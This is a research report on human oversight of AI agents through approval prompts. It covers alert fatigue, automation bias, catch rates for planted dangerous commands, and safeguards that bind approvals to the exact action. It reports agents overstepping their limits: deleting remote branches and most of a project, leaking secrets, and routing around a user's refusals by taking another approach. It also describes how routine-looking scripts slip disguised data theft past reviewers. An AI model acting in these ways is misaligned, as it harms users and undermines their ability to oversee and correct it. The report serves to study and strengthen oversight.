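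The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to reduce. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher, and only one improved detection. In that one, they mixed in bursts of trials with many targets and told people whether they had answered correctly, but this also increased false alarms.

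These miss rates suggest that even a conscientious reviewer with a clear display may miss harmful requests when almost every request is safe. They don't predict how many harmful actions a reviewer will approve, because searching an image differs from judging a command or an email. In an experiment with coding agents, reviewers' catch rate fell over the session.

### Overridden medical alerts

Clinical software alerts doctors to problems such as dangerous drug combinations and overdue tests. Here the careless response is to dismiss the alert, and "accepting" it means following its advice. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies that found clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts. It examines whether this happens because too many alerts are uninformative or because clinicians respond less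 to the same alert over time.

One study covered three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, including about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders. Overall, clinicians accepted under 1% of the drug alerts, which left little room to detect a further decline. For a typical clinician, more than a quarter of the reminders repeated one already seen for the same patient that year.

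After adjusting for factors such as how ill the patients were, Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder a clinician received per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Under that model, a clinician who averaged three more reminders per visit than a colleague would accept them at about a third of the colleague's rate (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a further 10% reduction. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no detectable difference.

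Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders shown to 46 clinicians and did not find the gradual decline in acceptance expected from habituation. An earlier study they cite did find a decline for alerts about recruiting patients into clinical trials, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation may therefore depend on the alert. A reminder about a different patient can still be informative, while the fifth reminder about the same patient usually isn't.

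These results compare clinicians with one another, so they don't prove that a clinician would pay more attention if given fewer reminders. Ancker and colleagues also didn't judge whether each override was a mistake. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) cautions that an override may reflect a duplicate message or a sound clinical decision. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate for drug-allergy alerts at two large medical centers rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. That rise could mean that doctors became less careful or that the alerts became less useful.

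### Warnings that most people heeded

Much of this evidence seems to support the view that users ignore security warnings whatever they say. Akhawe and Felt tested that view outside the laboratory with 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in May and June 2013. They counted how often users continued to the site:

| Warning | Continued in Firefox | Continued in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
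| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Five of the six warnings stopped most of the users who saw them. The sample included only people who had agreed to share usage data. Akhawe and Felt thought these people might be less cautious than average, so the share of all users who heed the warnings could be even higher.

The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right. Certificate warnings were much less reliable; an earlier study found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered false warnings. People may have learned which warnings to believe, although the warnings also differed in appearance and in the danger they described.

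Design probably explains part of the gap between the two browsers' certificate warnings. Firefox's had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. But Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on each visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site with a faulty certificate and visits another nine times. The same behavior would produce one click-through from two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine from ten in Chrome (90%). Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, which could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) write in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* that better designs had since raised the share of people who heeded warnings, though earlier research suggested that many still didn't understand them.

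These users saw warnings only occasionally. Dividing the number of Chrome warnings by the number of browsers that displayed them gives an average of fewer than three malware warnings and fewer than four certificate warnings in about five weeks. A coding agent can ask for approval dozens of times while carrying out one request. Akhawe and Felt's results are good evidence that people can heed occasional, credible warnings, but don't show that they would give the same attention to a constant stream of routine questions.

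### Which requests invite a careless yes

A history of harmless requests is probably the best predictor of careless acceptance, because it fits the visual-search results, the repeated medical reminders, and the difference between malware and certificate warnings. The number of requests matters too, but frequent requests are usually also harmless, and none of these field studies fully separates the two effects.

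People are also more likely to answer automatically when requests look alike, especially if the important difference is hidden. Chrome showed the specific certificate error in the main warning, and click-through rates varied by 24 percentage points between errors. Firefox showed it only in a later dialog, where users confirmed between 80% and 88% of the time for all the common errors. Few people look for hidden details. Chrome users opened the "Help me understand" link on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened "Technical Details".

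Timing matters when a request arrives after someone has decided what to do. Android displayed an app's permissions after the user had pressed "Download". In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Fraudulent login requests to US users peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people were expecting a genuine one. Cisco Talos suggests that attackers chose the hour for that reason, though its data don't show whether people accepted more often then.

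Another risk is that people can answer without thinking, and extra clicks alone may not help. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed the warnings more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as necessary. Number matching differs from extra clicks because the user can't finish without information from the login screen.

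Finally, people have more reason to say yes when refusing doesn't make the requests stop. Weinert recommends automatically changing the password of a user who receives suspicious login requests, because the attacker then can't send more. CISA advises companies to investigate refused requests, since each may mean someone has stolen a password.

A coding agent's request to run another test command has most of these features. It resembles earlier requests, nearly all of which were harmless, and it interrupts work the developer has already decided to do. The developer can approve it with one keystroke, while refusing may only lead the agent to propose a slightly different command.

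## Why do people accept what a machine proposes?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. Unlike habituation, it does not require repetition, so people can approve a bad request even if it is the first they have seen all day. Complacency, a related problem, is monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it has worked well so far.

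Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong suggestion, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. A user who clicks "Allow" on an email can make both mistakes at once, by accepting the wrong Priya as the recipient because the agent proposed her and by overlooking the hidden page of salaries because the agent didn't mention it.

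### A flight simulator with an imperfect assistant

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research from the 1990s, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told participants that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always accurate.

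Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 of the same events for those without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one person followed none.

Participants guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so exaggerated faith in the aid doesn't explain these errors. Both kinds of error were more common among people who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map.

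The aid still improved performance overall, from 83.68 correct responses to 88.67. The aided group gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and lost about six on the 12 it didn't.

Skitka then tested several remedies with 48 people working alone and 48 pairs. Some participants were told that they could check the aid's instructions, some were told that they must, and some were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. None of these measures reduced omission errors. Teaching people about the two errors reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. The order to verify, the "Verify" label and the second person made no detectable difference.

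The second person also had multiplication problems to solve, so a partner with no other task might have helped more. But the result for the label gives little reason to think that an approval prompt telling users to review the action carefully would help much.

### Expertise, training and workload

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experimental research and found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, so these effects are not limited to student participants. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. The review also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Skitka's study is a partial exception because training cut commission errors by about a third, but the trained participants still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

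Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as the joystick task did continuously in the simulator. A developer who answers an agent's prompts while writing something else is also dividing their attention, and may not look at the evidence that would show a command is wrong.

People also accept more errors when correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. People with more favorable attitudes toward AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions. Many approval prompts are likewise easier to accept than to refuse with a useful explanation.

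### Supervisors without practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation can make the work left to people harder. Its examples came mainly from industrial plants, where machines had taken over the routine work and operators stepped in when something went wrong. An emergency demands more skill than normal operation, but an operator who only watches gets no practice. Physical skills decline without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. Former manual operators could rely on what they had learned before automation, but Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have those skills.

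She also doubted that people could monitor well. Even a motivated person can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, and making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." People can also click a required "Allow" button without noticing what they are approving.

Bainbridge argued that when a company installs a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the operator can't verify each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. She called this an "impossible task". Her suggestions included having the computer work by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient, and giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift or practice on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need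 human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

Her paper is a short argument that draws on earlier studies, so it explains why supervisors might fail but doesn't measure how often they do. Unlike a plant emergency, an approval prompt gives reviewers time to think, but the time helps only those who know the work well enough to recognize a mistake.

### Checking a coding agent's work

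*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people notice a coding agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each used an agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, a defect made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, a silent defect broke a written requirement but passed the check. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functionality.

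Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a clearer view of an agent's work can also raise people's confidence without improving detection.

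In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory check, for example by running the code again or asking the agent to look for errors. But the extra check often couldn't have revealed the defect. One function was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. It still gave the right answer on the supplied example and on a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero.

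In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of these they didn't recognize what it meant. Others trusted the tests. One participant, who had run some test cases and the automatic check, said, "When both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's view that a supervisor needs to know the underlying work, and they suggest that familiarity with the machine is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

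After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterward, while their confidence hardly changed. The feedback may have made them more careful, but they also had more practice by then.

A visible failure may have had a briefer effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence that alertness fades after a single success.

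The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Participants also had nothing at stake, and one said they would have checked more on a serious task. They reviewed finished code, which they could run and edit, while someone approving a command before it runs has less evidence.

### Watching a browser agent on manipulative websites

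Some websites use "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built websites with 16 such designs. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks themselves and supervised eight more by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and participants could pause it or skip ahead to show disagreement.

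Averaged across the designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising an agent. They did better when supervising on ten designs, equally well on four and worse on two. (Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped on 14 of the 16, which doesn't match their figures.) They attribute the improvement to caution. Participants often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, even if they hadn't identified the manipulation.

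Some of the credit belongs to the agent. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 designs by itself and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. People supervising it got their worst results on those five:

| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
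| Pre-selected settings that assume consent | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

An agent that asks for confirmation depends on a person's judgement in these situations. Supervisors fell for the manipulation 46% of the time on average, compared with 67% for people working alone. Each percentage in the table comes from only about a dozen people, so the differences between individual designs are uncertain.

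Supervision also narrowed people's attention to the path the agent had chosen. Participants said they noticed no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent selected or the tab it opened. "I did not even see other ones," one said of the alternatives. Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then revisited the website and decided they were probably too small.

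Some of this inattention was harmless, because a misleading claim about a product doesn't matter if the agent never considers buying it. But supervisors who see only the agent's choice can't tell whether they would have preferred something else. Thirteen participants had to guess the agent's reasons, and one of them assumed it had picked the cheapest product. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live page, and often missed actions as the page changed.

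### Does using agents make people worse supervisors?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It argues that people who delegate work to agents get less practice at doing it and at weighing evidence, so their skills decline. They then rely more on shortcuts and approve actions they haven't properly examined. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, training may favor agents whose plans are easy to approve, which would weaken scrutiny further.

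The explanation with the best direct evidence is that people use shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Dissanayake and colleagues observed the same reliance on tests in their experiment. These studies show how people supervise agents now, but they don't show that earlier use of agents made people worse at it.

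Evidence for declining skills is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into other uses of automation and on people's own accounts. They also cite initial evidence from a brain-activity study that found reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "my coding skills are getting rusty". A direct test would follow people through months of agent use and measure whether they caught fewer errors than similar people who had kept working by hand. *Looks Fine to Me* found no link between agent experience and detection, which gives no support to the idea that skills erode quickly, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest effect.

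The training step is the most speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" feedback loop. Their evidence comes mainly from chatbots, where users prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily. A similar preference could affect agents trained on users' approvals, but that is an inference from a different kind of product.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize one step of a longer plan as it unfolds. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. But even if they are right that skills decline, the cause would be delegation more than supervision. A developer who still writes some code by hand would keep practicing, which is why they recommend regular unaided work.

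### When it makes sense to accept

Checking everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Several people interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that they checked less when the stakes were low or the agent had done well before. This can be a sound use of time. A check is worth making when

p × d × H > c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that the check would catch the harm, H is the cost of the harm, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, a check catches half of the harmful ones, and each takes ten hours to repair. Checking then saves an average of 0.3 minutes per action (0.001 × 0.5 × 600), so a check that takes longer than 18 seconds costs more time than it saves.

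Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much could be lost. With $1.5 billion at risk, as at Bybit, even a one-in-a-million chance of theft would justify spending $750 on a check that catches half of such thefts.

A good record can also mislead when the next action is unlike the earlier ones. An agent that has run hundreds of harmless tests may still choose the wrong recipient for an email. Summer Yue's agent behaved well on a test inbox but not on her real one. Attackers make past reliability even less informative because they can create situations where the agent fails.

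Users may not know the true error rate, since an error they miss looks like a success. If an agent makes a silent mistake in 5% of tasks and its user notices 39% of those mistakes, as in the coding experiment, the user will see mistakes in only about 2% of tasks. A user who decides how much to check based on the mistakes they see will check too little.

Skitka's simulator results show that a reliable aid can be worthwhile for one purpose and harmful for another. With the aid, people gave about 11 more correct responses on events it handled properly and six fewer on events it mishandled. It was therefore a net benefit only if a mistake on a mishandled event did less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the others. According to NASA training slides, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails.

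Accepting a suggestion is hardest to justify when good contrary evidence is easy to check. Skitka's participants had accurate gauges on the same screen as the faulty instructions, although the joystick task competed for their attention. A user who knows Priya's address needs only a few seconds to compare it with the one in the prompt.

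## How often do people catch a harmful agent action?

Suppose two people each review 1,000 agent actions, 10 of which are harmful. The first refuses 2 harmful actions and 20 harmless ones. The second refuses all 10 harmful actions and 12 harmless ones. Both have approved 97.8% of the actions, but the first has let eight harmful actions run and the second has let none run.

The approval rate hides this difference because harmful actions are rare. The share of requests that a reviewer refuses is

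p × c + (1 − p) × w

where p is the share of actions that are harmful, c is the catch rate and w is the wrongful refusal rate. If 1% of actions are harmful, a reviewer who used to miss them all and now catches them all refuses only one more request in a hundred. Becoming slightly fussier about harmless requests would lower the approval rate just as much.

Catch rates have ranged from under 14% to about two-thirds in tests that planted harmful actions or used a fixed set of actions labeled in advance.

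### One dangerous command in a coding session

The lowest figure comes from the experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, the organizers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals.

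Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. With a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%. (Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.)

The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue may explain this drop, but it can account for only a small part of the total misses. If the catch rate had stayed at 17% throughout, about 179 testers would have refused the command and 874 would still have approved it. Some of those approvals may reflect habits that testers brought from earlier work with similar prompts.

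The fall may also be partly due to differences between the testers. Anthropic does not say how many testers saw the command late, or whether the organizers chose the moment at random. Someone who approves quickly gets through more prompts, so the testers who had already answered 50 may have been less careful from the start.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result could mean that one tester in seven reads every prompt, or that every tester reads one prompt in seven. If an agent attempted ten harmful actions in front of the same person, the chance that they would refuse at least one would be about 14% in the first case and about 77% in the second.

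The test conditions could have raised or lowered the catch rate. The testers were not in their own codebases, so they may have been less careful because they had no work of their own to protect. They may also have been more careful than usual if they knew they were being evaluated. The dangerous command was probably easier to spot than many real ones, because the organizers inserted it and it didn't arise from the agent's work. Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes harmful actions that look like reasonable problem-solving. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches from the remote copy as well. A reviewer could read that command in full and still think it was what the user wanted.

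The announcement does not list the commands or describe the testers' skills in detail. They are "paid professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in the caption on Anthropic's chart. The announcement also does not report how often they refused harmless prompts, which makes the 13.6% harder to interpret. If they refused harmless prompts about as often as Claude Code users refuse prompts in general (3% of the time), they were more than four times as likely to refuse the dangerous one. By that comparison, the 5% refusal rate late in a session would be barely better than refusing at random.

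Anthropic had a product change to justify. In March, it had written that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to automated review was "arguably a regression". The two statements are compatible if few people approve carefully. The experiment provides good evidence of what paid testers did while focused on something else, but little evidence of how well a person can do when reviewing is the main job.

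### Tests in which people caught more

People did much better in a browser game that asked them to approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, written by the game's author, analyzes more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Seven percent approved everything.

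In Yan's study, 34 people without a software background approved or refused each of the 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the participants had assigned, and seven went beyond what they had asked for. Participants blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

| Test | Harmful or excessive requests | What people were doing | Catch rate | Harmless or necessary requests refused |
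|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | One per session | An ordinary coding task | 13.6% | Not published |
| scalex.dev's game | About 34% of commands | Looking for threats | About 66% | 45% and 59% for two of the safe commands |
| Yan's study, with every action needing approval | 7 of 18 actions | Supervising an assistant | 59.6% | 5.9% |

The difference fits the low-prevalence effect seen in visual search, because threats were common in the game and in Yan's study. The game also warned its players, which gave them reason to be suspicious. Its author points out that threats are much rarer in real work and says the game is not an academic study. But the three tests also differ in their participants, commands and displays, so they don't show how much rarity alone matters.

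The catch rate also depends on which actions count as harmful. One of the excessive actions in Yan's study was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. They blocked 68% of the other excessive actions. They most often blocked a public post announcing that the user was traveling, which only seven allowed. About a third let the assistant buy a $25 lounge pass, and about a third let it read private messages. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because a traveler might want a lounge pass they hadn't asked for.

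Players in the game missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35% of those that opened files outside the task, including files of passwords and keys. The command they missed most often, at 64.7%, ran one of the project's scripts with a routine-sounding name. Players could see in the agent's log, just above the prompt, that the script would send data to an outside address. They approved three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

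If the commands in Anthropic's experiment were as clearly dangerous as the company says, most of its testers could probably have recognized them. The game's players missed fewer than one in eight of the most obvious commands, even under time pressure. Many players may have been experienced developers, since the game attracted attention on the technology forum Hacker News, but a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the testers' 86% miss rate.

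The game offers some further evidence of fatigue. scalex.dev grouped players by the number of commands they completed, which avoids comparing short sessions with long ones. In every group, players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end. Players may also hurry to fit in more commands as time runs out, so the decline isn't necessarily due to the number of prompts.

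### What Claude Code users approve and switch off

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's March post, and 97% according to its August post. Neither post explains how the company counted, so the rise could mean that users became less careful, the agent became more reliable, or the company changed its method.

Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which at least shows that they don't approve everything it proposes. Anthropic says that with permission prompts, developers may have to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

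In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of the program had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because the interpreter can run almost any code. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

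A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command at least once. Approval rates for prompts don't count actions that ran without one.

People seem to approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which cites Anthropic's usage data, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% after about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That can work well when a mistake is easy to undo, but an interruption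 may come too late to save a deleted file.

### What developers say about their own reviewing

Usage data can't show why someone clicked "yes". For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

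Interviewees gave some of the reasons. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another found reading and approving each request exhausting. A third complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as proof of what a user wants. A program that learned from these clicks could permanently allow actions that someone approved only because they were tired.

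In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they took more care when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain wider privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. Being more lenient about reading is a sensible way to avoid damage, but it is less useful against theft, because an agent can leak a password it has only read. Although 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, a reviewer who is skimming may not notice that a file is sensitive. In the game, too, players were about three times as likely to miss a request to open files outside the task as an obviously destructive one.

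Several interviewees also paid less attention when the agent was working in a sandbox or another controlled setting. If Anthropic's testers did the same in their test environment, they would have caught fewer dangerous commands there than in their own projects.

A catch rate counts a refusal as a success even if the agent later does the same harm another way. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

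Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may not be any more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Careful code review doesn't make up for approving actions carelessly, because a file that an agent reads or a message it sends may leave no trace in the finished code.

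Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Since hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, something the survey didn't measure probably explains both answers, such as how much risky work people give their agents or how frank they are in surveys.

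Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were less likely to approve actions without close review for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

These surveys rely on volunteers' self-reports, and each respondent decided what counted as reading carefully or as a close review. Salerno and colleagues think more people have become careless than admit it. Comparing their survey with Anthropic's experiment also suggests this. Nearly half of the practitioners surveyed said they read requests carefully, but fewer than one in seven testers in the experiment refused a dangerous command. The two groups were different people in different settings, but if careful reading were as common and consistent as the survey answers imply, more of the testers should have noticed the danger.

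### When agents damage files

To study what happens when a bad action isn't stopped, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is developers' nickname for running an agent without approval prompts.) The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and come mostly from GitHub, where users report problems with software. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness not shown to cause harm. They excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

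Among the 207 cases of harm or demonstrated attack, agents overwrote or corrupted files in 44%, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The damage reached beyond the project in 42%. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent and 31% were easy to reverse.

Zhong and colleagues judged that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, about three-quarters, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run a project's set-up script appears routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

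People may remove restrictions that get in the way of ordinary work. One user of Cursor, another coding tool, turned off its deletion protection so the agent could clear duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These reports can't provide a catch rate, because people rarely complain publicly about an action they refused. They also leave out most of the harm that nobody noticed. Users discovered the damage immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known, but someone who never discovers a leaked password can't report it. Careful reviewers might not have prevented all 105 cases, since many reports had several causes. Zhong and colleagues blamed the model in 168 reports and the software that controls its tools in 218. After the researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, an AI agent did much of the remaining labeling, and the researchers reviewed its work.

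### How much control do people exercise in everyday use?

None of these sources measures how often developers catch harmful actions in their own projects. Together, they make it unlikely that routine approval reliably stops a rare harmful action. The usage data show that many people switch off the prompts, the surveys show that many skim the prompts that remain, and the damage reports show that actions nobody examined have destroyed real work. The evidence that people get worse at catching harmful actions over a session is weaker.

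The share of all harmful actions that a person stops is

share of harmful actions that reach a prompt × catch rate at the prompt

In mid-2026, a quarter of Claude Code sessions bypassed the prompts. If harmful actions were equally common in all sessions, people with the testers' catch rate of 13.6% would stop about 10% of them. Even people who caught 90% of the harmful actions they saw would stop only about 68% of the total. Broad standing rules would reduce both figures further.

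The calculation would be too pessimistic if people skipped prompts mainly when little could go wrong. Some practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed do relax because a sandbox limits the damage. But Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom compensated with closer review or more safeguards. In their survey, 65 developers worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, these developers reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did.

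## How can an approval screen show what will actually happen?

Some approvals fail even when the reviewer is careful, because the screen describes one action and the software carries out another. Designers of digital signature systems call the remedy "what you see is what you sign", meaning that the details a person approves should be the ones that take effect. This requires a trusted display, whose content neither the agent nor an attacker can alter, and binding, which ensures that the approved action is the one that runs.

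A safe approval needs a trusted display and a signature that covers only the exact request shown. At Bybit, each signature covered the exact request, but the signers relied on a false web page. If the display were trusted but the signature did not cover the exact request, the recipient could be changed after the click.

### One payment, from record to execution

Suppose an agent asks to pay a €240 invoice from a firm called Harbour Print. A system with both safeguards could handle the payment like this:

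1. The program that will make the payment records the exact action in a fixed format. The record contains the account to debit, the payee's name and account number, the amount, the invoice reference, an expiry time and a number that the program will accept only once. The agent's language model doesn't write the record.
2. The program computes the record's digest, a short fingerprint. The common SHA-256 method turns data of any length into 64 hexadecimal characters. The same record always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different record that matches it.
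3. A trusted device receives the record, computes the digest for itself, and displays the payee, account number and amount.
4. If the user agrees, the device signs the digest with a secret key.
5. Just before paying, the program computes a new digest from the payment it is about to send and checks that the signature fits. If it does, the program pays and cancels the one-time number, so that nobody can use the same approval to pay twice.

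In an invented example, the approved digest begins with 4e19. If one digit of the recipient's account number changes after approval, the new digest will be completely different and might begin with b7c2. The signature no longer matches, so the program blocks the payment.

The device has to compute the digest itself in the third step. If it accepted one from the computer, an attacker who controlled the computer could send the details of the Harbour Print payment with the digest of a different payment.

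The final check catches only changes made after approval:

| What goes wrong | What the user sees | Final check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account number changes after approval | The right account | Fails | The program refuses to pay |
| The agent chooses the wrong account from the start | The wrong account | Passes | The money goes astray unless the user notices |
| A false screen hides a wrong account | The right account | Passes | The money goes astray, and the user had no chance to notice |

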